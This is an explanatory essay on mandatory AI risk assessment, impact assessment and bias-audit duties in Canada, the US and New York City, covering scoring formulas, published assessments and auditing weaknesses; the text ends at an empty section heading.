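# Mandatory risk assessment and documentation in AI regulation: how the duties are designed, whether they work, and how they are gamed

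## What the duties are and how a document is meant to reduce risk

Mandatory risk assessment is regulation that requires an organisation to examine the harm its own activity could cause and to write down what it finds. In AI regulation the duty falls on the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, or on the deployer, which uses the system in its own work, and sometimes on both. A risk assessment is a structured judgement of what harm the system could do, how likely and severe that harm is, and what the organisation will do about it. It is usually called an impact assessment when it focuses on the people the system affects, such as job applicants or benefit claimants, rather than on the system's own failures.

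Such duties are fairly new to AI. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a study of how to audit AI systems, noted that the law had historically required few AI audits. They listed seven laws and bills that were changing this, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016, Canada's 2019 directive on automated decisions in government and New York City's 2021 law on hiring software. The list was not exhaustive, and the number of such laws has grown. China requires a filing before a chatbot is released to the public, and California now places duties on the developers of the largest models. For the most part, these laws require a document rather than set a limit on how much harm a system may do. Lawmakers expect the work of producing and checking the document to reduce the harm.

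### Five duties

Laws of this kind combine five duties, and a legislature can impose any one of them without the rest.

The duty to assess requires an organisation to think about harm before or while it acts. American meat plants have had such a duty since the late 1990s. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes how each plant must list the hazards at every stage of processing, choose the points where it can control them, and set a limit for each point.

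The duty to keep documentation requires a written description that others can check, covering the system's purpose, design, data, tests and limits. This is separate from assessing risk, because an engineer can find and fix a flaw without recording it, and a deployer can file its supplier's specification without ever assessing the system.

A duty to write a document does not always include a duty to publish it. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but it treats the plans as proprietary, so people who live next to a plant cannot read them.

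Incident reporting deals with what has already gone wrong. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the governor's request about the most capable AI models, lists the choices a legislator has to make: which events count, what a report must contain, who must report and who may choose to, and who receives the reports. Some systems accept confidential reports to encourage people to come forward, such as the one NASA runs for the US aviation regulator.

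The last duty is to have an outsider check the work. Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom the organisation hires, from third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, whom it does not hire. New York City's hiring law and the EU's Digital Services Act both call for an "independent" auditor, but Cen and Alur class the auditor under both laws as external, which means the audited company is also the auditor's client.

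### Where the idea came from

Most of these duties are modeled on the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires federal agencies to evaluate how a proposed action would affect the "quality of the human environment" and to report the findings in an environmental impact statement. The Act reached private firms early, because courts applied it to any project that needs federal money or a federal permit (Selbst 2021, *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*). *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash 2006) compares the planning duties that governments now place on businesses with those the Act placed on agencies.

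The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, applied the idea to software in April 2018. Its report *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) proposed a process for public agencies that buy or build automated decision systems. Before committing to a system, an agency would publish its definition of "automated decision system", disclose the system, assess its likely effects on different communities, and propose a way for outside researchers to examine it in use. The public could then comment. People who thought the assessment was inadequate could go to an oversight body or a court, which might stop the agency from using the system. The agency would repeat the process regularly, perhaps every two years.

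Much of this deliberately departed from the impact assessments in EU data protection law. Reisman and colleagues noted that organisations need not share those assessments with the public and that the process has no built-in outside review. They also warned of the main danger, that without oversight an assessment could become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget".

Engineers developed their own forms of documentation. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. A datasheet records who collected the data, why and how they did so, and which uses suit it. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that state what a trained model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people and under different conditions of use. Both were voluntary and mainly served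 readers who might reuse the data or the model. Those readers want different information than a regulator does, or a person whom the system has refused a loan.

### From the document to a lower risk

A file on a server does not make anyone safer. For it to lower a risk, something like the following has to happen:

1. The organisation learns something about its system in the course of writing.
2. It acts on what it has learned, by changing the system, restricting its use or dropping it.
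3. An outsider tests whether the account is true and whether the action worked.
4. Someone with authority imposes a consequence if the answer is no.

A duty can sometimes work through learning and action alone, when the organisation discovers a problem it wants to fix. People may also look harder from the start if they expect a competent reader and a real penalty. But each step can fail even when the paperwork is in perfect order.

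A hypothetical consumer lender uses a tool that scores applicants on how likely they are to repay. The tool was trained on 50,000 past loans, but only 40 went to seasonal workers, such as farm hands and hotel staff, because the lender's staff used to turn nearly all of them away. This year 10,000 people apply, including 1,000 seasonal workers. The tool refuses 700 of the seasonal workers, 600 of whom would have repaid. Refusing loans to these 600 people is the main harm the tool does.

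The file has a true entry under every heading. It states the tool's purpose, describes the data, names a responsible manager, and sets out a procedure for staff to override a score. It also gives an accuracy of 94% on past loans, and approval rates by sex and by age group, all within the lender's tolerance.

The assessor doesn't learn whether the tool misjudges seasonal workers, because they checked only the categories in the template, sex and age. The accuracy figure doesn't help, because misjudging all 40 seasonal workers in the data would change it by only 0.08 of a percentage point. The lender also has no repayment records for people it refused. To find out whether they would have repaid, it would have to lend to some of them and wait, which costs money.

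Suppose an analyst notices anyway and proposes such a trial. The manager declines to pay for it and lists the override procedure in the file as the mitigation. This adds a paragraph to the file, but the tool still refuses the same 700 people, and staff spend two minutes on each refusal and override almost none.

An auditor hired by the lender then receives the file without the tool and confirms that no section is missing. Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access, which means they can send a system queries of their own choosing and see its answers but not its inner workings. With that access, the auditor could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the pattern of income, and the gap would soon appear. The pairs would only establish that the tool counts seasonal income against people. Whether it is wrong to do so depends on whether rejected applicants would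 have repaid loans they never received. Cen and Alur also concede that black-box tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it follows good practice.

Finally, if the law punishes only a missing file, the lender has broken no rule, even if a regulator learns of the gap. Each applicant knows that their own score was too low but knows nothing about the other 699.

A legislator might try to fix this by writing a number into the law, but that risks a different failure. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose the law requires women's approval rate to be at least 80% of men's. A lender approves 50% of men and 37% of women, a ratio of 74%. It then offers loans of a few hundred pounds to women just below the cut-off,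 and each loan counts as an approval. The women's rate rises to 41% and the ratio to 82%. The lender now meets the requirement, but a woman who wants to borrow enough for a car is no more likely to be approved than before.

### Four questions for comparing laws

Two laws can require the same file from this lender and still affect its behavior very differently, depending on the answers to four questions.

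*Who decides that the duty applies?* If the lender decides privately, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a missing document breaks the law, a problem known as null compliance that became familiar under New York City's law. Reisman and colleagues wanted every agency to publish its definition of a covered system, even if it believed it had none, so that the public could judge whether the definition was reasonable. They accepted that the line is hard to draw. A definition broad enough to include a spell-checker creates too much paperwork for an agency, while a narrow one can leave out the software that assigns children to schools.

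Someone has to decide what the document must contain and what counts as passing. Vague requirements are hard to enforce, but detailed ones remove the flexibility that makes this kind of regulation attractive. Coglianese and Lazer contrast the Massachusetts rule, which asks for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to identify options, with a federal rule on chemical accidents that lists the operating phases a plant's written procedures must cover, from initial startup to emergency shutdown. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, so someone must choose the starting presumption and the threshold of evidence. If the presumption is that the tool complies, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to show otherwise. The threshold determines how often the audit will fail a compliant tool or pass a noncompliant one.

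It matters who reads the document, whether they have the skill to test it, and when they read it. Canadian regulators approve fish processors' safety plans in advance, while American regulators, who have fewer resources, look at the plans afterwards.

A bad finding may have no consequence, trigger a duty to consult or correct, or lead to a ban on using the system.

The table applies the questions to four designs that Coglianese and Lazer, Reisman and colleagues and Cen and Alur describe.

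| Design | Who decides that it applies | Who sets content and pass mark | Who reads and can test | What follows from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US meat plants: hazard plans | The regulator, by rule | The regulator lists the steps; the plant sets its own limits | Government inspectors on site, who may take samples | The plant must correct the cause and keep affected products off the market |
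| Massachusetts: toxics plans | The statute, by quantity of chemicals | The state, in general terms; the plant picks the options | A state-authorised planner certifies the plan; the public cannot read it | The plant need not carry out its plan |
| EU data protection: impact assessments | Largely the organisation, by judging whether the risk is high | The regulation lists the headings; the organisation judges the risk | Often the organisation alone | Consultation with the data protection authority if the risk is high |
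| 2018 proposal for public agencies | The agency, under a definition it must publish | The agency, subject to public comment | The public and outside researchers | A challenge that can stop the agency from using the system |

### What paperwork can be expected to do

Scholars who have studied these duties disagree about how much to expect of them, partly because they have different purposes in mind.

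Prescribing a technology works when firms are similar and change slowly, and limiting harmful output works when the regulator can measure that output cheaply. Where neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer argue for management-based regulation, which intervenes at the planning stage by requiring firms to analyse their own risks and devise their own controls. Firms know their processes better than any inspector, may find cheaper remedies, and are more likely to respect rules they wrote themselves. The argument only partly fits the invented lender. Anyone with the data can count approvals by sex, so a limit on output is feasible there, but nobody can simply count the rejected seasonal workers who would have repaid.

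Coglianese and Lazer use a small model to set out the conditions under which their case holds. Let P1 be the penalty a firm expects if it does not plan, P2 the penalty if it plans but does not follow through, C the cost of planning, and M the firm's gain or loss from carrying out the plan. The firm learns M only by planning, so it must decide whether to plan using an expected value, E(M). It plans if E(M) − C is greater than −P1, and it follows through if M is greater than −P2. A duty to plan is enough when M is positive and the firm merely lacked a reason to look. This is the theory behind the Massachusetts law, under which about 80% of facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. They think that more often a firm gains from neither planning nor following through, so the regulator has to enforce both.

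Enforcing both can discourage a firm from planning, which Coglianese and Lazer illustrate with numbers. A firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million. E(M) is then $100,000, and the firm plans if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, and the regulator would force the firm to adopt it at a cost of $2 million, E(M) drops to minus $100,000. Without a penalty, the firm would then rather not plan, even if planning were free. The penalty for not planning has to exceed $100,000 plus the cost of planning to change that, and even then the firm does best by searching where it expects to find nothing. Forcing firms to act on what they find can therefore reduce what they learn from planning, unless the regulator can judge the quality of the search. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that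 this is hard, because a firm may have both the opportunity and the incentive to hide the hazards that only its expertise would reveal.

Another reason for disclosure, given by Bommasani and colleagues, is that legislators know too little to write good rules. Developers know the most about their models but publish little of what they know. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index rates developers of large general-purpose models on reports that they submit themselves. The average score was 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models in use. A duty to disclose would give governments evidence for deciding whether to make further rules and what to put in them. On this view, a document can be worth having even if it changes nothing at the firm that wrote it.

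They do not think that disclosure is enough. They cite tobacco manufacturers, whose own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while their public statements stressed doubt. They therefore adopt the motto "trust but verify" and call for outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers. To the charge that disclosure can replace real change, known as "transparency washing", they reply that journalists, researchers and civil society can use published information, especially if there is a plan for analysing it. That is plausible, but it rests more on historical analogy than on measurement. They also grant that the effects of transparency are often hard to measure because they are diffuse and indirect.

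Sceptics start with how organisations respond to vague laws. The notes to *Organizations and Law*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations, summarise a 1992 article by the sociologist Lauren Edelman. It argued that American civil rights law forbade discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers worked out the meaning for themselves and measured their own compliance. Edelman had already traced this process in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), which applied event-history analysis, a statistical method for studying when organisations adopt a practice, to personnel practices in 52 organisations. Edelman found that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s had made arbitrary management look illegitimate, and that formal procedures for fair treatment spread. The study doesn't show how much these procedures helped employees. Edelman's later work was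 more critical, arguing that policies and grievance offices can symbolise equality while hiring and promotion go on as before, and that judges come to accept the symbols as compliance.

Power (1999) argues in *The Audit Society* that society expects more assurance from audits than they can deliver, and that organisations that reshape themselves to be auditable may do their real work worse. For the lender, this would mean better files and more staff to maintain them, but the same 700 refusals.

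Selbst shares some of this scepticism about algorithmic impact assessments but is less pessimistic. An assessment has two aims: to make developers consider social effects early, and to create a record that policymakers can learn from. Selbst argues that the first aim will be hard to achieve in the short term, because firms will interpret the duty in ways that serve their wish to avoid liability and make a profit. Using professional assessors may not solve this, since they depend on the same firms for business. But the record can be useful even if compliance is patchy, and the habit of keeping it may help change the industry's culture over time.

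This puts Selbst's position close to the California group's, and the same doubt applies to both. Patchy compliance does little damage if the gaps are random, but they are unlikely to be random if firms look for problems where they expect to find none. A legislator who read a hundred files like the lender's would learn a lot about approval rates by sex and age, but would have no reason to ask about seasonal workers.

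## Canada and the United States: government agencies assess their own systems

Canada was among the first countries to make an AI risk assessment compulsory, and it imposed the duty on its own departments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for the federal civil service, issued its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020. The directive covers any tool that makes or supports an "administrative decision", meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a visa or pay a benefit. It does not cover systems still in testing or officers of Parliament such as the Auditor General.

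Before a covered system goes live, the department must itself complete an online questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The answers produce a score, which determines which further duties apply.

### How the score works

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its May 2026 version, calculates a raw impact score from 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Most of the points come from questions about the system's data (55) and its effects on people (52). Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, produce a mitigation score and cover consultation and safeguards such as bias tests, audit trails and appeals. The tool takes 15% off the raw score only if the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system at one of four levels.

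| Level | Score | Expert review | Who may decide | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | None | The system alone | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | One expert | The system alone | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | Two experts | A person makes the final decision | The department's deputy head, its top civil servant |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | Two experts | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

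The duties in the table come from the directive's 2023 text. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, a June 2025 amendment strengthened senior officials' accountability and the rules on testing. Under the current guidance, the type of expert review and the amount of human involvement still depend on the system's impact level. From Level II upwards, the 2023 text also requires a public notice and an analysis of how the system affects different groups. The directive sets no score above which a system is prohibited.

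Suppose a department builds a tool that decides disability benefit claims. The department's answers give a raw score of 99 out of 169 (58.6%), which puts the tool at Level III. The department has 61 of 77 mitigation points (79.2%) and gets no deduction. At Level III, two experts must review the tool, the deputy head must approve it, and an official must make every final decision.

The team then looks for one more point. An earlier version of the form gave one point for keeping a log of the occasions when staff overruled the system. Adding the log brings the department to 62 points, or 80.5% of the maximum, so the tool's score falls to 99 × 0.85 = 84.15, or 49.8%, and the tool drops to Level II. The log has therefore removed the requirement that a human make the decision, and the tool may refuse claims without anyone looking at them. The department also now needs only one reviewer and no approval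 from the deputy head.

Any raw score from 87 to 99 would also fall from Level III to Level II. The formula takes off the same 15% whether or not the safeguards address the risks that produced the score. There is still a case for the deduction, since it rewards departments for adopting safeguards and 62 points is a demanding target. The example shows a weakness in the formula, not something departments are known to exploit, and neither of the two employment insurance assessments discussed below earned the deduction.

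The instructions also favour departments that don't check thoroughly for risks. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious when the question is about a safeguard, because an unknown safeguard earns no points, but when the question is about a risk, a department that never checked gets the same score as one that checked and found no problem.

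### What departments have written

Two assessments from the employment insurance programme show how this works. When new information arrives about a claim, officers may have to recalculate it, and the claimant may turn out to have received too much, too little or the right amount. The department trained a model to predict the outcome so that claims could be closed where the model predicted no change. The main danger is that the model closes the claim of someone who is owed money.

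Employment and Social Development Canada has published two files titled *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. The first covers a one-off model, which had a raw score of 27 and was placed at Level II. The second covers a model for the regular workload, which grows by about 300,000 items a year. That model scored 30 but was placed at Level I. The department used a newer version of the questionnaire for the second assessment, presumably with a higher maximum score, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Because of its higher level, the one-off model needed a peer review and a public notice, while the model for the regular workload needed neither.

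The same analyst completed both forms. On the first, the analyst answered "Yes" when asked whether the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which added three points. On the second, the analyst answered "No" without explanation, although both forms concern the same benefit.

The written answers have little substance. When asked why it expected little or no effect on people's rights and freedoms, the department replied that the model would reduce the backlog and ease officers' workload. It pasted the same paragraph under five other questions, including the one on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. The paragraph gives a reason to want the model but doesn't address whether the model could harm anyone.

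In the first file, the department estimated that a recalculation had around a 10% chance of changing a benefit, and wrote that the model identified "no change" claims with 90% accuracy. It did not define accuracy. If 90% of the claims that the model closes need no change, the model does no better than closing claims at random, because about 90% of all claims need no change. If the model instead identifies 90% of the claims that need no change, it may be useful, but the figure doesn't show how many of the claims it closes belong to people who are owed money. The department estimated that such a person would lose a median of $300 and an average of $900. The later file repeats the 90% figure but omits the dollar amounts.

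As safeguards, officers would check a random sample of the closed claims and recalculate any claim that a client asked about, though a client would have to suspect a mistake before asking.

An assessment more careful than those in the employment insurance files can still leave out what matters to the people affected. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the assessment of a system that sorts visitor visa applications. The immigration department placed the system at Level II. It can approve an applicant's eligibility but cannot refuse anyone, and officers make the final decision without seeing the rules it used to sort the file. The National Research Council reviewed the model, praised its documentation, and suggested trying more complex techniques. The department kept its simpler decision tree because it was easier to explain.

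Even so, only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer, and the department noted repeatedly that supporting material, such as its bias-testing process, was not public. The assessment contains little about which features of an application the system uses or how sorting affects what happens next. The department rated the effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Das and colleagues compared the assessment with posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration, where applicants tried to work out why officers had refused them and how long they would wait. One pregnant woman wanted her parents to visit before the birth and feared that another refusal would hurt their later chances.

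The Reddit evidence is limited. Only about 5% of the posts fell into the groups the researchers analysed, people with bad experiences are probably more likely to post, and the posts don't show that the sorting system caused any particular delay or refusal. The objection to the questionnaire still holds, because a system that selects some files for faster processing also affects the people whose files it doesn't select, even if it never refuses anyone.

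Treasury Board officials described the quality of assessments as uneven across departments but improving, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. The June 2025 revision added more detailed questions and more room for explanations.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's consultation paper, *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, also listed the timing of publication among the challenges. The directive's 2023 text now requires departments to publish before a system enters production. The first employment insurance file describes a model that "has been used", which suggests that the department wrote at least part of the file after the model was in use.

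Departments should complete the questionnaire twice, at the start of design and again before launch, but they have to publish only the second version. Without the first, readers can't compare the two to see whether the early assessment led a team to drop a data source or add a human check, which would be the best evidence of whether the exercise works.

### How many systems have an assessment

The World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy research group, counted 22 published assessments in August 2024, more than four years after compliance became mandatory. Nearly half came from the immigration department. Researchers writing in The Conversation had earlier counted 18.

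The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) later announced a much longer list, a register of over 400 systems from 42 institutions. Officials assembled it from existing records, including impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests. They left out AI inside low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers.

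Most of the listed systems may not need an assessment, and the two counts are 15 months apart, so the difference between 400 and 22 is not a count of violations. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that only 39%, about 160 systems, were in production. Departments used 86% of the systems internally, and 21.4% drew on personal information. An internal tool for searching documents, for example, probably makes no decision about anyone. However, only 42 of the federal government's more than 200 departments and agencies appear in the register, so it is incomplete if any of the others use AI.

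The register fields that Das and colleagues describe include purpose, users, vendor and data sources, but not whether the directive applies to a system or where to find its assessment. The legal scholar Teresa Scassa (Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*) had suggested linking each system to its assessment, noting that only some assessments were on the government's portal. Without the link, an outsider who finds no assessment cannot tell whether the agency failed to comply or the directive did not apply, a problem known as null compliance.

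The Secretariat oversees compliance and could presumably find out. The directive lets it seek any consequence that the Financial Administration Act, the statute on managing public money, allows and the Treasury Board considers appropriate. One part of government therefore decides how strictly to enforce the directive against another.

### The American federal government

The United States first required federal agencies to list their AI uses. A December 2020 executive order required them to publish yearly inventories, and Congress wrote a similar duty into law in 2022. In 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies for the president, added duties to assess and test AI systems. It replaced those duties in April 2025 with memorandum M-25-21.

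The memorandum focuses on "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, but an agency can conclude that its own system does not meet the definition. If the system does meet it, the agency must test the system before deployment and complete an impact assessment that covers its purpose and expected benefit, data quality, likely effects on privacy and civil rights, and cost. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment, and an official must accept the remaining risk. Agencies must also monitor the system, train its operators, and offer people a way to appeal where appropriate.

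Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they were following these practices. They must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding, in writing, that meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report waivers to the Office of Management and Budget and publish a summary.

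Unlike Canada's directive, the memorandum has no scoring formula to exploit, and it requires agencies to stop using a system that fails. But agencies do not have to publish the impact assessment, so the public sees only the inventory entry and has to trust that the assessment is sound.

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, checked how far the US government had carried out two executive orders and a statute on AI. They searched public records for each of 45 requirements and could verify that agencies had met fewer than 40%. They also looked at up to 220 agencies and found that nearly half had not published an inventory, including some with demonstrable uses of machine learning. The study may understate compliance with some requirements, because it would miss compliance that agencies didn't make public. This limitation doesn't apply to the inventories,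 which agencies were required to publish.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits US agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had submitted inventories listing about 1,200 current and planned AI uses, and that 15 of the 20 inventories had gaps or errors. In a separate audit in 2024, it examined the two cybersecurity uses on the Department of Homeland Security's list, and officials conceded that one was not AI. The department had reviewed entries before publishing them but had not checked whether they were AI.

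In July 2025 the same office reported that selected agencies had listed 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 in 2023. Their listed uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. Some of this increase must be real growth and some may be better reporting, but the totals don't show how much is due to each. They also don't show whether an agency tested a given system properly.

### An outside check in New York City

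In 2023, New York State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI in New York City agencies, a problem that self-reporting can miss. The audit covered January 2019 to November 2022 and sampled agencies including the police and the child welfare service. His office has separately audited enforcement of the city's hiring law.

Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes the office's follow-up audit, published in August, which found that as of April the city had only partly carried out the recommendations. The city had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun assessing risks. It still had no complete inventory, no consistent standards across agencies and no formal process for complaints from the public. Agencies reported their own tools, and the risk assessments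 took place on a "consultative or voluntary basis".

The city replied that its annual report in March had listed a record number of algorithmic tools. This doesn't answer the auditor, because even a record number of entries can leave out an important tool. The city was due to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to evaluate agencies' tools and handle complaints. City Hall had budgeted six positions for the office and announced little else about it.

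The audit shows that an outside body with access to the agencies can discover that an inventory is incomplete, which someone reading only the inventory usually can't. The audit did not measure harm to residents, and one city's agencies may not resemble a national government's.

### What outsiders have done with the lists

Defenders of publication argue that even an incomplete list is useful, because journalists, lawyers and researchers can find systems in it that they would not have known to ask about. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration lawyer who uses Canada's published assessments to understand systems that affect clients. Das and colleagues found from the Canadian register that a name-matching tool at the border agency, which flags high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other listed system. Anyone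 can also compare the two employment insurance files and ask why the answer on public scrutiny changed.

These examples show that readers can learn something, but not that agencies change what they do. The hard case is a system whose users have strong reasons to keep it quiet, such as Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app that immigration officers use on people they stop. The Department of Homeland Security included the app in its 2025 inventory, published in January 2026. The inventory named the vendor, NEC, which had not been public. It also listed the app as high-impact and already deployed at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, while the agency's impact assessment was unfinished. M-25-21 requires the assessment before deployment, but agencies had until April 2026 to document their compliance, so an outsider could not easily tell whether the agency had broken the rule. 404 Media had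 revealed the app's existence in June 2025, about a month after officers began using it and seven months before it appeared in the inventory.

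## New York City: published bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use certain hiring software to have an outsider measure it for bias every year and to publish the figures. The City Council passed the law in 2021, and enforcement began on July 5, 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that no other jurisdiction had yet required bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Canadian and American federal agencies assess their own systems, whereas under the New York law a private employer hires an auditor, who produces a table of numbers that anyone can compare with a familiar benchmark.

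### What employers must do

The law applies to an "automated employment decision tool". Under the official guidance, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the tool must use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, help the employer make a decision about hiring or promotion, and "substantially" assist or replace human discretion. The city's rules define the last condition narrowly. A tool meets it only if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

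Screening out applicants at an early stage counts as an employment decision, but searching a bank of CVs for people to invite to apply does not, because those people have not yet applied. The job must be based at an office in the city or, if remote, be attached to one.

Before using a covered tool, the employer needs an audit that is less than a year old. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, with the source of the data and the date it started using the tool. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool on them, and say which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. It can do this with a general notice on its careers page.

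Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting. They also write that enforcement depends on complaints and that the law gives applicants no right to sue.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for audits. According to the department's guidance, the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer whose audit shows that its tool rejects nearly every woman who applies has complied with the law once it has posted the figures and the notice. The employer may well be breaking other laws against discrimination, but a different city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, handles those complaints.

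### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants that the tool moves forward. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median in place of the selection rate.

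Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline from federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of "adverse impact". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces workplace civil rights law, calls it a rule of thumb. A lower ratio can be lawful if the employer shows that its criteria are relevant to the job, and a higher ratio doesn't rule out discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't mention the rule, but it requires employers to publish the figures needed to apply it.

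Auditors must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The table shows the results by race for an invented employer with 2,200 applicants.

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 900 | 450 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 400 | 192 | 48% | 0.96 |
| Hispanic | 375 | 165 | 44% | 0.88 |
| Black | 300 | 129 | 43% | 0.86 |
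| Native American | 25 | 8 | 32% | 0.64 |
| Race unknown | 200 | 70 | 35% | Not calculated |

Only the ratio for Native American applicants is below 0.8. But the auditor is allowed to leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these 25 applicants make up about 1%. Without them, the lowest published ratio is 0.86.

The exclusion has a statistical reason. Even if the tool gave each of the 25 Native American applicants a 50% chance of advancing, eight or fewer would advance about 5% of the time, so a single year's figure is weak evidence. But the exclusion also means that a group that is small at most employers may go unmeasured year after year.

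Dropping a small group can also change the ratios of all the others. Suppose the tool had advanced 15 of the 25 Native American applicants, or 60%. That would be the highest rate, so the ratio for Black applicants would be 43 / 60 = 0.72. If the auditor left those 25 people out, the ratio would go back to 0.86.

The applicants of unknown race matter more, because there are 200 of them. The auditor must report how many there are but leaves them out of the ratios, and the city doesn't allow auditors to infer anyone's race or sex. Suppose that 100 of them are Black and the tool advanced 20, while the other 100 are white and it advanced 50. The true selection rate for Black applicants is then 149 out of 400, or 37%, and the true ratio is about 0.75, but the published ratio is still 0.86. The low selection rate in the last row of the table might make a reader suspicious, but the law doesn't require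 the auditor to publish that rate.

### What 116 published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Their collection had 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting each combination of tool and job position separately. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several, far more applicants lacked this information than had it.

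To see how much the missing applicants could change the results, they assigned all of them to one group at a time, assuming first that the tool had advanced none of them and then that it had advanced all of them. For Black applicants in the table, this gives a selection rate from 129 / 500 to 329 / 500 and an impact ratio from 0.52 to 1.32. By this method, the true ratio could be below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios they could test.

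The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. Both percentages describe what the data cannot rule out, so neither is an estimate of how many tools are biased.

Even as published, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. All of these ratios came from breakdowns by race, alone or combined with sex. In 54% of the audits, a ratio was above 1, which should be impossible because the law compares each group's rate with the highest group's rate. This generally happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the benchmark. If the tool in the example advanced 60% of Native American applicants and the auditor still used white applicants as the benchmark, the audit would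 show a ratio of 1.2.

An auditor may use "test data" when an employer has too little data of its own. The city has set no requirements for test data, and 16% of the reports used it. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. In another audit, the test data gave every group the same selection rate, so the audit could not have shown a disparity.

An auditor may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed some data or is using the tool for the first time. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted about tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to include results from the same analyses. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

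Employers choose their own cut-offs, so an audit based on the median score can miss disparities in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a scored test and 50 of each score above the median. The audit reports a ratio of 1, meaning that men and women have equal rates. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 5% / 15% = 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores for this reason.

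Some companies drew confident conclusions from limited data. One dashboard marked every result green although the audit used only test data. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

### Looking for an audit as an applicant would

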